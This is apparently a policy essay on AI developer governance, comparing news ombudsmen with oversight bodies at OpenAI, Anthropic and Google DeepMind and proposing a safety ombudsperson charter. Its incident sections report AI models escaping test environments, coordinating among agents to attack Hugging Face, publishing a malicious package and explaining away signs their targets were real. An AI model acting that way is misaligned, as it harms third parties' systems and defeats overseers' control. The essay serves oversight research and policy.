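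In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

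OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but it has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The problem began during training and continued during testing, so the committee's power to delay a release was little help. The committee could have required other safety measures, but only if someone had told its members about the problem.

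The committee's members may not have the means to find out for themselves. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping them. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the coalition may be reading too much into his words. The contract that should give the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions is also secret, although California's attorney general was due to receive a copy.

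By 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his views, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026). He may well have been asking hard questions in private, but the public knew as little about that as CBS's viewers knew about Kenneth Weinstein's memos.

The newest member, Paul Christiano, has been more outspoken. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a research centre on the subject. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself, appointed him on 9 September, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low.

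Christiano published a warning about the organisation on the day of his appointment, which few new directors do. The warning therefore contains nothing he learned on the committee, and it cannot show whether he could publish the committee's findings. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's decisions are private.

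### Where the committee gets its information

A board committee needs staff to tell it about dangers. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described how this worked at OpenAI at the time. A Preparedness team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group. That group decided which cases to send to management and the board, and it could recommend doing nothing.

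The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members from removal. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees to tell them when to overrule the chief executive.

Caputo suggested modeling safety teams on independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would approve appointments to the teams, members would be protected from removal, and a separate fund would pay for their work. This would slow decisions and cost money, as he conceded, but protecting someone's job is much less disruptive than giving that person a veto.

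OpenAI has weakened its internal safety oversight. It dissolved the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower safety framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that the new one does not. The older framework is still in effect, but OpenAI did not write it to comply with those rules.

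Even a board with formal power over the chief executive can fail to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. This was a more extreme version of what happened at Dow Jones, where the committee's veto did not keep the editor in the job.

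### Anthropic's trust and officer, and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic has placed some oversight above its board of directors, in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Caputo explains that the trust gains power over time, until it can determine the direction of the whole company. This power comes from choosing directors, and under terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the members of the Dow Jones committee did.

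A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which is its weak point. Caputo also cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who doubts that structures of this kind can restrain the profit motive. The trust's main power also works slowly. Trustees can replace a director who neglects safety, but the public would not learn about a particular test result that way.

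Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether the company may continue training or release a model. They send their reasoning to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff can report breaches of the framework to the officer anonymously, and they can take complaints about the officer's own conduct to the directors through a separate channel. Newspapers rarely had a separate channel for complaints about the ombudsman.

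Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post in 2024. A founder can probably stand up to colleagues more easily than a new recruit. But an officer who has approved a release will find it awkward to report later that the release was a mistake. Jeffrey Dvorkin's objection to giving news ombudsmen managerial authority applies here too.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council considers extreme risks from more powerful systems. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president, have chaired the first, and the co-founder Shane Legg has led the second. Google's public descriptions of the councils mention no terms of office, limits on removal or right to publish. Senior executives like these can get a council's advice acted on quickly,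 but they are reviewing work that they and their colleagues are responsible for.

### Staff reporting channels and the law

An engineer or tester will often notice a danger before any director does. What happens next depends on whether that person trusts the company's reporting channel and is legally allowed to go outside it.

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused stood to lose company shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the agreements would have barred even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about serious risks.

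OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after this controversy, and in the summer of 2025 it was still the only one of six leading developers to have done so. Whistleblowing organisations and AI researchers then began campaigning for the others to publish theirs, along with evidence of how well the channels worked. One insider told the campaigners that using the official channel would probably bring subtle penalties rather than dismissal. A published policy would not prevent such penalties, but figures on what happened to past reports might show whether the fear was justified.

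California's general whistleblower law protects workers who report illegal conduct to the government or within their company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a company could, without breaking any law, release a model that helps people make biological weapons, and that an employee who reported it would have no protection under that statute.

SB 53, the AI safety law that California enacted in September 2025, partly fills the gap. Large developers must give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. While SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI criticised it for protecting too few disclosures. A danger had to threaten more than 100 people or $1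 billion in damage, and arise in one of four specified ways. The final law lowered the threshold of 100 people to 50, but it still leaves out many serious dangers.

SB 53's duty to inform directors is useful because a manager cannot simply keep a report from them. It is also the part of the law that most resembles an ombudsman's reporting line. But the law protects disclosures to the authorities and to people inside the company with power to act, and gives nobody a right to tell the public.

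California's SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans and penalises them for breaking those plans or lying about them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a programming model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI could face millions of dollars in penalties if the state investigated and the accusation proved accurate.

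Other places protect staff in different ways:

- **New York and Illinois** have general laws that protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Neither law is specific to AI.
- **The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act**, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would extend similar protection to AI workers across the country. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take that protection away.
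- **The European Union** requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A worker who reports a breach of EU law and gets no appropriate response in time may then go public.

The European rule comes closest to giving staff a right to publish, but it covers only breaches of EU law, and workers must try other routes first unless there is an imminent danger or a similar reason. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and they defend this limit because a broader law might let disgruntled employees give valuable technical secrets to competitors. Their concern is reasonable, but the limit leaves employees no protected way to tell the public when a government office does nothing about a warning.

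### Insiders who wanted to publish

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's team on AI ethics, left the company in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had been fired. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review and that the paper ignored relevant research.

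The paper came out in 2021, so its argument still reached the public. Many employers review their researchers' papers, and Dean's criticisms may have had merit. But Google controlled both the review and Gebru's job, and the paper was about a technology Google was developing.

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on friendlier terms. He had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for much more powerful AI. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's, but he had come to find them too restrictive and wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere. His departure involved no accusation of a cover-up, but OpenAI still lost an experienced internal critic because of its publication limits.

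The dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was much more bitter. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information, and that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its protocols.

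Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees, according to Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (2026). They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company defended its decision, citing a "breach of trust."

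Dvorkin had warned news ombudsmen about that phrase, but his warning doesn't prove that OpenAI misused it. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce its rules on handling them, and it may enforce those rules more readily against its critics. Without the investigation's evidence, an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart. If the researchers did pass confidential material to a safety group, the federal bill as introduced would not have protected them.

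Some insiders have resigned instead. 凤凰网 reported that a researcher left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. He gave up his access to later evidence, as did the members who left Axon's board.

### What Anthropic chose to disclose

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an account of how its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking security tests that required them to break into a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

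The assessment corrected what Anthropic had published on 30 July, when it disclosed three incidents after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it also blamed the models' behaviour. They had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

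Anthropic admitted that what the models had written did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, and promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour. This is good evidence of candour, because the second account was much more embarrassing than the first.

Anthropic decided whether and when to publish the assessment and what to include. Neither its trustees nor its Responsible Scaling Officer had a stated right to release it if management preferred to keep it private. Readers can therefore judge only the failures that Anthropic disclosed. Art Nauman could warn readers of The Sacramento Bee that an empty corrections column did not mean the paper had made no mistakes, but nobody at Anthropic has the job of giving such warnings.

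### How outsiders affected disclosure

Outside scrutiny improved Anthropic's account before METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for an investigation METR had agreed to conduct. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information.

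One incident became public through a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

Companies usually keep some control over what invited testers publish. When METR (2025) reviewed the safety testing of an OpenAI model, OpenAI checked the report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper because the company considered such drafts confidential. The reference was a small piece of evidence about how OpenAI had followed up one of METR's recommendations. METR told readers about the deletion, which is much better than making it silently.

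Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since waiting can't fix that.

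OpenAI went further in November by inviting assessors to work inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

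Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

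The most useful term may be a modest one, OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, Apollo should at least be able to tell readers that its view was limited. Margaret Sullivan had a similar advantage at The New York Times, where she could print an editor's refusal to talk to her. But Apollo's team will leave after four months, and OpenAI can decide whether to invite it back.

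### How the roles score

The scores below are judgements based on published terms, and unpublished contracts might change some of them. Tenure is strong if management cannot remove someone for an unwelcome finding. The reporting line is strong if findings go to people above or outside management, and publication is strong if the person can release findings without the company's approval. A partial score means the protection exists but has a serious gap.

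| Role | Tenure | Reporting line | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partial: state conditions protect the committee, but its members have no published term | Partial: belongs to the nonprofit, whose directors mostly also run the company's board | Weak: no stated right or duty to publish |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2024 rules) | Weak: the chief executive appoints members, who rotate yearly | Partial: reports to management and can send cases to the board | Weak: no stated right |
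| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023 terms) | Partial: trustees elect their successors, but shareholders can change the terms | Strong: sits above the board and elects directors | Weak: no stated right |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Weak: an employee with no stated protection from removal | Partial: decides with the chief executive and informs the board and the trust | Weak: no stated right |
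| Google DeepMind's councils | Weak: no published terms | Weak: executives lead them | Weak: no stated right |
| Staff reporting under SB 53 | Partial: the law bans retaliation, but only for certain staff and dangers | Strong: directors must receive reports every quarter | Weak: no protection for going to the public |
| Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | Weak: a four-month pilot | Strong: its members work for an outside organisation | Partial: it can publish reports and explain the limits on its work, subject to OpenAI's disclosure rules |

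## Tenure, reporting line and publication terms for an AI safety ombudsperson

No role at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind combines secure tenure, a reporting line outside management and a right to publish. A company could give a safety ombudsperson all three. But most of the evidence on how such terms work comes from newspapers, and an AI developer differs from a newspaper in ways that should change the terms.

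### Where the comparison with newspapers fails

Most of the evidence about a model's safety stays inside the company, so outsiders cannot check it as readers can check a newspaper story. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals a test's exact conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders would therefore struggle to check both the company's claims and the ombudsperson's, and could not easily correct an ombudsperson who exaggerated.

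Publishing is also more dangerous at an AI lab than at a newspaper. A newspaper that fully explains its mistake risks embarrassment or a lawsuit, but a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could teach criminals to do the same. A safety ombudsperson therefore can't reasonably ask for freedom to publish anything, as a newspaper columnist can.

News ombudsmen judge stories after publication, and the CBC's verdict on Senator McPhedran's complaint took at least eighteen months. A newspaper can still correct a story after that long, but an AI developer may not be able to undo a release. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that a company cannot take back a model once it has let the public download it. Models can also be dangerous before release, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

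The CBC's ombudsman applies a published code, but many promises in AI safety frameworks are too vague to judge whether a lab has kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first framework, in which OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative". An ombudsperson cannot find a breach of a rule that is too vague to apply, but could still usefully tell the public about the problem.

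The lessons about employment apply despite these differences. An AI developer, like a newspaper, can dismiss a critic, decline to renew the contract, pay the person to leave quietly or abolish the post. The lesson about silence also applies, because outsiders learn nothing from an adviser who reports only in private. But an AI developer cannot rely on outside complaints the way newspapers relied on complaints from readers, because outsiders cannot complain about a test they have never heard of.

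### Tenure and money

The ombudsperson should serve a single five-year term and then take no other job at the company for two years. An ombudsperson who could not be reappointed would not need management's goodwill, and a job ban like the CBC's would reduce the temptation of a comfortable position afterwards. No study has compared five-year terms with three-year ones, so the length is a judgement. Caputo observes that yearly rotation leaves OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group little time to build institutional memory. He also cites the Federal Reserve's 14-year terms, which would be far too long in a field that changes this quickly.

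A panel of three people from outside the company should appoint the ombudsperson and have the sole power to remove them. The charter would name the first panel, whose members would then choose their own successors, as the Dow Jones committee did. That committee also showed that people with secure positions can still be passive, so the panel should have few duties, each with a firm deadline.

An ombudsperson should be removable only for serious misconduct or long incapacity. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, and that a member's substantive decisions never count as such a reason. The charter should go further and state that publishing a finding under its rules is never misconduct, so that the company can't call an unwelcome finding a "breach of trust".

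The panel should publish its reasons for any removal, and the ombudsperson should have the right to publish a reply. The ombudsperson should stay in the post until the panel decides, because a remedy that comes only at the end of a case may come too late, as Jacqueline Smith's lawsuit against the Pentagon shows. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, similarly wants the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act to let courts issue injunctions as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that an employer has retaliated.

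In a real emergency, such as evidence that the ombudsperson is selling secrets, the panel could suspend that person's access within a day, and a deputy with the same powers would take over. The deputy would also step in if the ombudsperson resigned or died. The panel should fill any vacancy within 60 days so that the company cannot keep the post but leave it empty, as the Pentagon appears to have done.

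A single term makes the post easier to abolish, so the charter should be a contract between the company and the panel that the panel can enforce in court. The company would have to give a year's public notice before abolishing the post, and the current ombudsperson would finish the term. A promise to keep the post forever would be stronger, but few companies would sign it.

Management should also be unable to cut the ombudsperson's budget. Otherwise, a company that regretted the appointment could leave the office short of staff. Schuett and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that runs the board. The board has more than 20 members and an annual budget of $20 million. An ombudsperson with a few investigators would need much less, but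 should have the same arrangement, with the budget for the whole term in the trust from the first day.

### Two recipients for every finding

The ombudsperson should send each finding to the company's independent directors, or to a trust such as Anthropic's where one exists. Executives and large investors should not count as independent. Findings must go directly to the directors or trust, because a report that passes through managers can arrive late, shortened or not at all. At OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive's appointees decided which warnings reached the board.

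The ombudsperson's findings should go to the board and, at the same time, to a body outside the company. Directors who know that someone else has read the same warning will find it harder to claim later that it was unclear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients of whistleblower reports. The outside body can't be relied on to protect the ombudsperson, though. The Pentagon dismissed Smith even though she had allies in Congress, so the protection has to come from the rules on removal.

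In the United States, the obvious choice for that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models, but it may not suit every finding. Tech Policy Press points out that CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates largely on national security, and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It could make good use of a finding about biological weapons, but a finding that managers had hidden a test result from the directors might be better sent to a state attorney general. Governments can also misuse their influence over a critic, as the Pentagon did, so the panel should be able to replace the recipient.

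The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would give developers seven days to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. This second deadline is useful because it would prevent a single department from withholding a grave warning.

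### The right to publish

The ombudsperson should be able to publish findings without the company's approval. The company should get a chance to correct facts, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend for auditors, provided that it cannot influence the conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval", and then made small edits in response to their comments. A week is reasonable for routine findings, but 48 hours would have to be enough when a launch is close.

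The company could also ask for redactions, but only of details that would help someone cause serious harm, security weaknesses it has not yet fixed, trade secrets, and private information about individuals. A reviewer appointed by the panel would decide on each request within the same 48 hours.

METR has already done something close to this reviewer's job. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and let METR read the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Anthropic gave the right reason for each cut, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the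 four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR accepted the cuts overall but thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

This shows that an outsider can judge redactions quickly and usefully, but METR could only comment on them after Anthropic had decided. METR also acknowledges that, in its work on the Frontier Risk Report, its reliance on good working relationships with the companies affected how readily it contested redactions, and that some interesting details were cut without any note to readers. The ombudsperson's reviewer should therefore have the final decision on redactions and take no other work from the company. A public log should record the length of every cut, the reason for it and the date when the reviewer will consider restoring the text.

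Deadlines matter because delaying a report can have much the same effect as vetoing it. NPR's executives had a draft of the foster-care report for almost 11 months before it appeared. An ombudsperson should publish routine findings within 30 days of completing an investigation, and urgent ones as soon as the 48 hours are over. The company should keep the findings on its website and link to them from the page announcing the model, so that it cannot hide them.

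The directors should then have five days to reply in public to each point. Portuguese law sets the same deadline for people criticised by RTP's ombudsmen. Requiring an answer to each point would rule out a general dismissal like the one NPR's executives gave.

If a finding concerns a breach of the safety framework and the model is not yet out, the launch should wait up to five days for the directors' reply, once for each finding. This is much milder than the rules Homewood and colleagues consider, under which a company would delay a release until it complied with its framework in key areas or in every area. They warn that such rules could be expensive and could tempt the company into hasty, inadequate fixes. The short wait leaves the decision with the directors, who can still launch the model if they explain why.

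### Access and triggers

An ombudsperson who sees only what managers choose to show will miss a lot. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may, sometimes unintentionally, hold information back, deliver it late or hide the important part in a long document. The charter should give the ombudsperson direct access to test results and internal messages about them, and the right to interview any employee alone. If someone refuses to cooperate, the ombudsperson should be able to publish the refusal. The ombudsperson does not need access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

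The ombudsperson should not have to wait for a complaint. News ombudsmen who did so rarely examined what readers couldn't see. Homewood and colleagues suggest tying reviews to events such as planned releases and major incidents. They note that staff tend to behave better when they expect a review, so it helps to hold one when the risk is highest. The company should have to notify the ombudsperson within a day of any of these events:

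- A test result breaks a limit in the safety framework.
- The company changes a limit, or the test for it, in the 30 days before a launch.
- A serious incident happens, including one during training or internal use.
- A senior member of the safety staff resigns, or managers begin discussing that person's departure.
- A reorganisation moves or closes a safety team, or cuts its budget by more than a tenth.

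The last two terms are meant to prevent a repeat of Marcus Brauchli's exit from The Wall Street Journal, which the committee there heard about too late. Under these terms, the ombudsperson could interview a departing safety researcher before the researcher signed anything, and no severance agreement could forbid the conversation. The company could still let people go and reorganise as it liked. Most departures and reorganisations are innocent, and a two-line note saying so would usually be enough.

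### An invented example, ten days before a launch

In this invented case, a company plans to release a model in ten days. One safeguard is meant to make the model refuse to help with biological weapons, but testers get past it in 60 of 500 attempts, a failure rate of 12 per cent. The limit in the company's safety framework is 2 per cent, or 10 failures in 500, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance. The head of products replies that 20 of the successful attempts used absurdly unrealistic prompts, and wants to launch on time.

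The table shows the case under three sets of terms. The first set resembles the terms at CBS News, where the ombudsman reports privately to executives. The second resembles those at Stars and Stripes, where the ombudsman had a column and an outside recipient but no protection from dismissal. The ombudsperson has seen the results in all three.

| Days before launch | CBS type | Stars and Stripes type | Proposed charter |
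|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A tester complains to the ombudsperson | A tester complains to the ombudsperson | The broken limit triggers an automatic notice |
| 9 | The ombudsperson tells two senior executives | The ombudsperson interviews the testers | The ombudsperson interviews the testers and the head of products |
| 8 | The executives consider it | The ombudsperson publishes a column and informs the outside body | The finding goes to the directors and the outside body; the company has 48 hours to correct facts and request redactions |
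| 7 | — | The company gives the ombudsperson five days' notice, without a reason | The reviewer removes the prompts but keeps the failure rate |
| 6 | — | Legislators write letters | The finding appears |
| 2 | — | The ombudsperson leaves | — |
| 1 | — | — | The directors' public reply is due |
| 0 | The executives launch or delay, and the public never learns of the problem | The company launches, and the post is empty | The company launches or delays, and the public knows why |

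The CBS type works well if the executives are sensible, because they hear about the problem within a day and can fix it without publicity. If they ignore it, the ombudsperson has no one else to take it to, and the company can still tell reporters that an independent person examined the matter.

Under the Stars and Stripes terms, the public has the advantage of finding out. But the ombudsperson loses the job, and nobody remains to check whether the company repaired the safeguard. The ombudsperson also has to guess which details are safe to publish, because there is no reviewer.

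Under the proposed charter, the ombudsperson can test the head of products' objection. Without the 20 unrealistic attempts, there are 40 failures in 480, or about 8 per cent, which is still four times the limit. The directors might delay the launch. They might instead go ahead and argue that the 2 per cent limit was too strict, and outsiders could then judge that argument.

The example suits the charter because the testers ran the right test and recorded the result honestly. If managers had quietly dropped the test months earlier, no result would have broken the limit and triggered the automatic notice. The ombudsperson would then have depended on an employee who noticed and was willing to speak up.

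### Why the ombudsperson cannot also be the confidential counsellor

That employee may want private advice first, but it would be a mistake for a company to save money by having the ombudsperson give it. *Nuts and Bolts*, Hoppe, Culhane and colleagues' guide to running a university ombuds office, describes an organisational ombuds's strict promise of confidentiality. The ombuds does not testify even in formal proceedings, and may break the promise only when there is an imminent risk of serious harm and no other reasonable option.

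Suppose the tester in the example tells the ombudsperson in confidence that a manager has deleted some of the failed tests. A counsellor would have to keep quiet unless the tester agreed to act, while a public critic would have to investigate and publish. If the ombudsperson publishes, other employees will stop confiding, but staying silent will leave the public with a finding that the ombudsperson knows is misleading.

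An ombudsperson should withhold names, as journalists do when they use what sources tell them. But withholding names is not enough to justify publishing what someone told the counsellor, because that person was promised it would not be published, while a reporter's source knows it probably will be. In a team of six, the information alone may also identify the person who gave it.

The exception for imminent harm doesn't solve this either. Hoppe and colleagues leave it to the ombuds to decide whether the exception applies, so an employee could not know in advance what would stay private. A company should have a counsellor and an ombudsperson in separate offices. The counsellor could explain to a worried employee how to approach the ombudsperson and what might follow, and would pass information on only with the employee's permission.

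### Internal audit, ethics boards, outside reviews and hotlines

Other researchers have proposed several ways to give AI developers independent oversight. In 2023 Schuett argued for internal audit teams. In his account, a chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that officer's methods. He acknowledges that the team would slow decisions, that managers might capture it informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

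*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got zero for internal audit. Microsoft had the highest score, 50 per cent. An internal audit team would greatly help an ombudsperson because it could examine the company's methods in more depth than one person can, but it reports to the directors rather than the public.

Schuett and colleagues consider an ethics board, which could advise the directors, review releases or hear from whistleblowers. They say a contract could make the decisions of a board outside the company binding, although they expect many companies to oppose giving it that much power. A board has a wider range of expertise than an ombudsperson and is harder to intimidate, but it is usually part-time. Schuett and colleagues caution that a board which can hold special meetings only at the company's request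 could not respond properly to an emergency, and that would be a serious defect ten days before a launch.

Newer proposals rely on outside firms. Homewood and colleagues propose reviews that would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Even the most comprehensive version would take place once a year. Brundage and colleagues propose more ambitious audits of the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They rank these audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

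A hotline would be much simpler than an ombudsperson. LawAI recommends that any federal law on AI whistleblowers create a formal way to report risks, such as a hotline or a government office that can handle secrets securely. Staff would know where to go, and their reports would reach officials equipped to deal with them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces a system that lets anybody report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and sends the report to several organisations at once. In July 2026 the system was at the demonstration stage, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

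| Proposal | Who does the work | Who gets the findings | What the public gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees independent of management | Board of directors | Usually nothing | Schuett |
| Ethics board | A group of outsiders or staff, often part-time | Directors or managers | Depends on its charter | Schuett and colleagues |
| Compliance review | An outside firm, perhaps once a year | Directors and managers | Anything from nothing to a detailed report, as the company chooses | Homewood and colleagues |
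| Frontier AI audit | Independent auditors, with extra reviews after major events | Directors, executives and sometimes regulators | A summary or redacted report | Brundage and colleagues |
| Hotline | A government office | The same office | Nothing guaranteed | LawAI |
| Safety ombudsperson | One full-time person with a small staff | Independent directors and an outside body | Findings, with a log of redactions | Terms proposed above |

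Auditors of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe would be better than an ombudsperson at judging whether a model is safe. But an ombudsperson is always at the company, knows the staff and can publish within days. A hotline gives employees somewhere to go if the ombudsperson is lazy, biased or too close to management. A company that could afford only one of these should probably pay for the audits, but the largest developers can easily afford several.

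### Candour, trade secrets and dangerous details

The most worrying objection is that staff will stop speaking and writing openly. Homewood and colleagues write that employees hold back from outside reviewers because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, or own shares that would lose value. Some may move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Lawyers may encourage this, because a document showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could prove negligence in court.

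No charter can prevent this entirely, but the ombudsperson can reduce it by naming senior decision-makers and not junior staff, and by publishing what the company decided without reconstructing every argument behind the decision. However, Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not mentioned to senior management. An engineer whose boss has ignored a warning, for example, may be glad to have someone else to tell.

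Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. LawAI worries that if the law protected every disclosure by an employee, companies could steal rivals' methods by hiring their staff. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An ombudsperson's findings will often involve no violation, so the company would have to permit disclosure in the charter. Letting one vetted person publish under a reviewer's supervision is a much smaller risk than the one LawAI describes.

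Security is also a fair concern. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. The ombudsperson's staff should therefore read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, using a system that records what they open.

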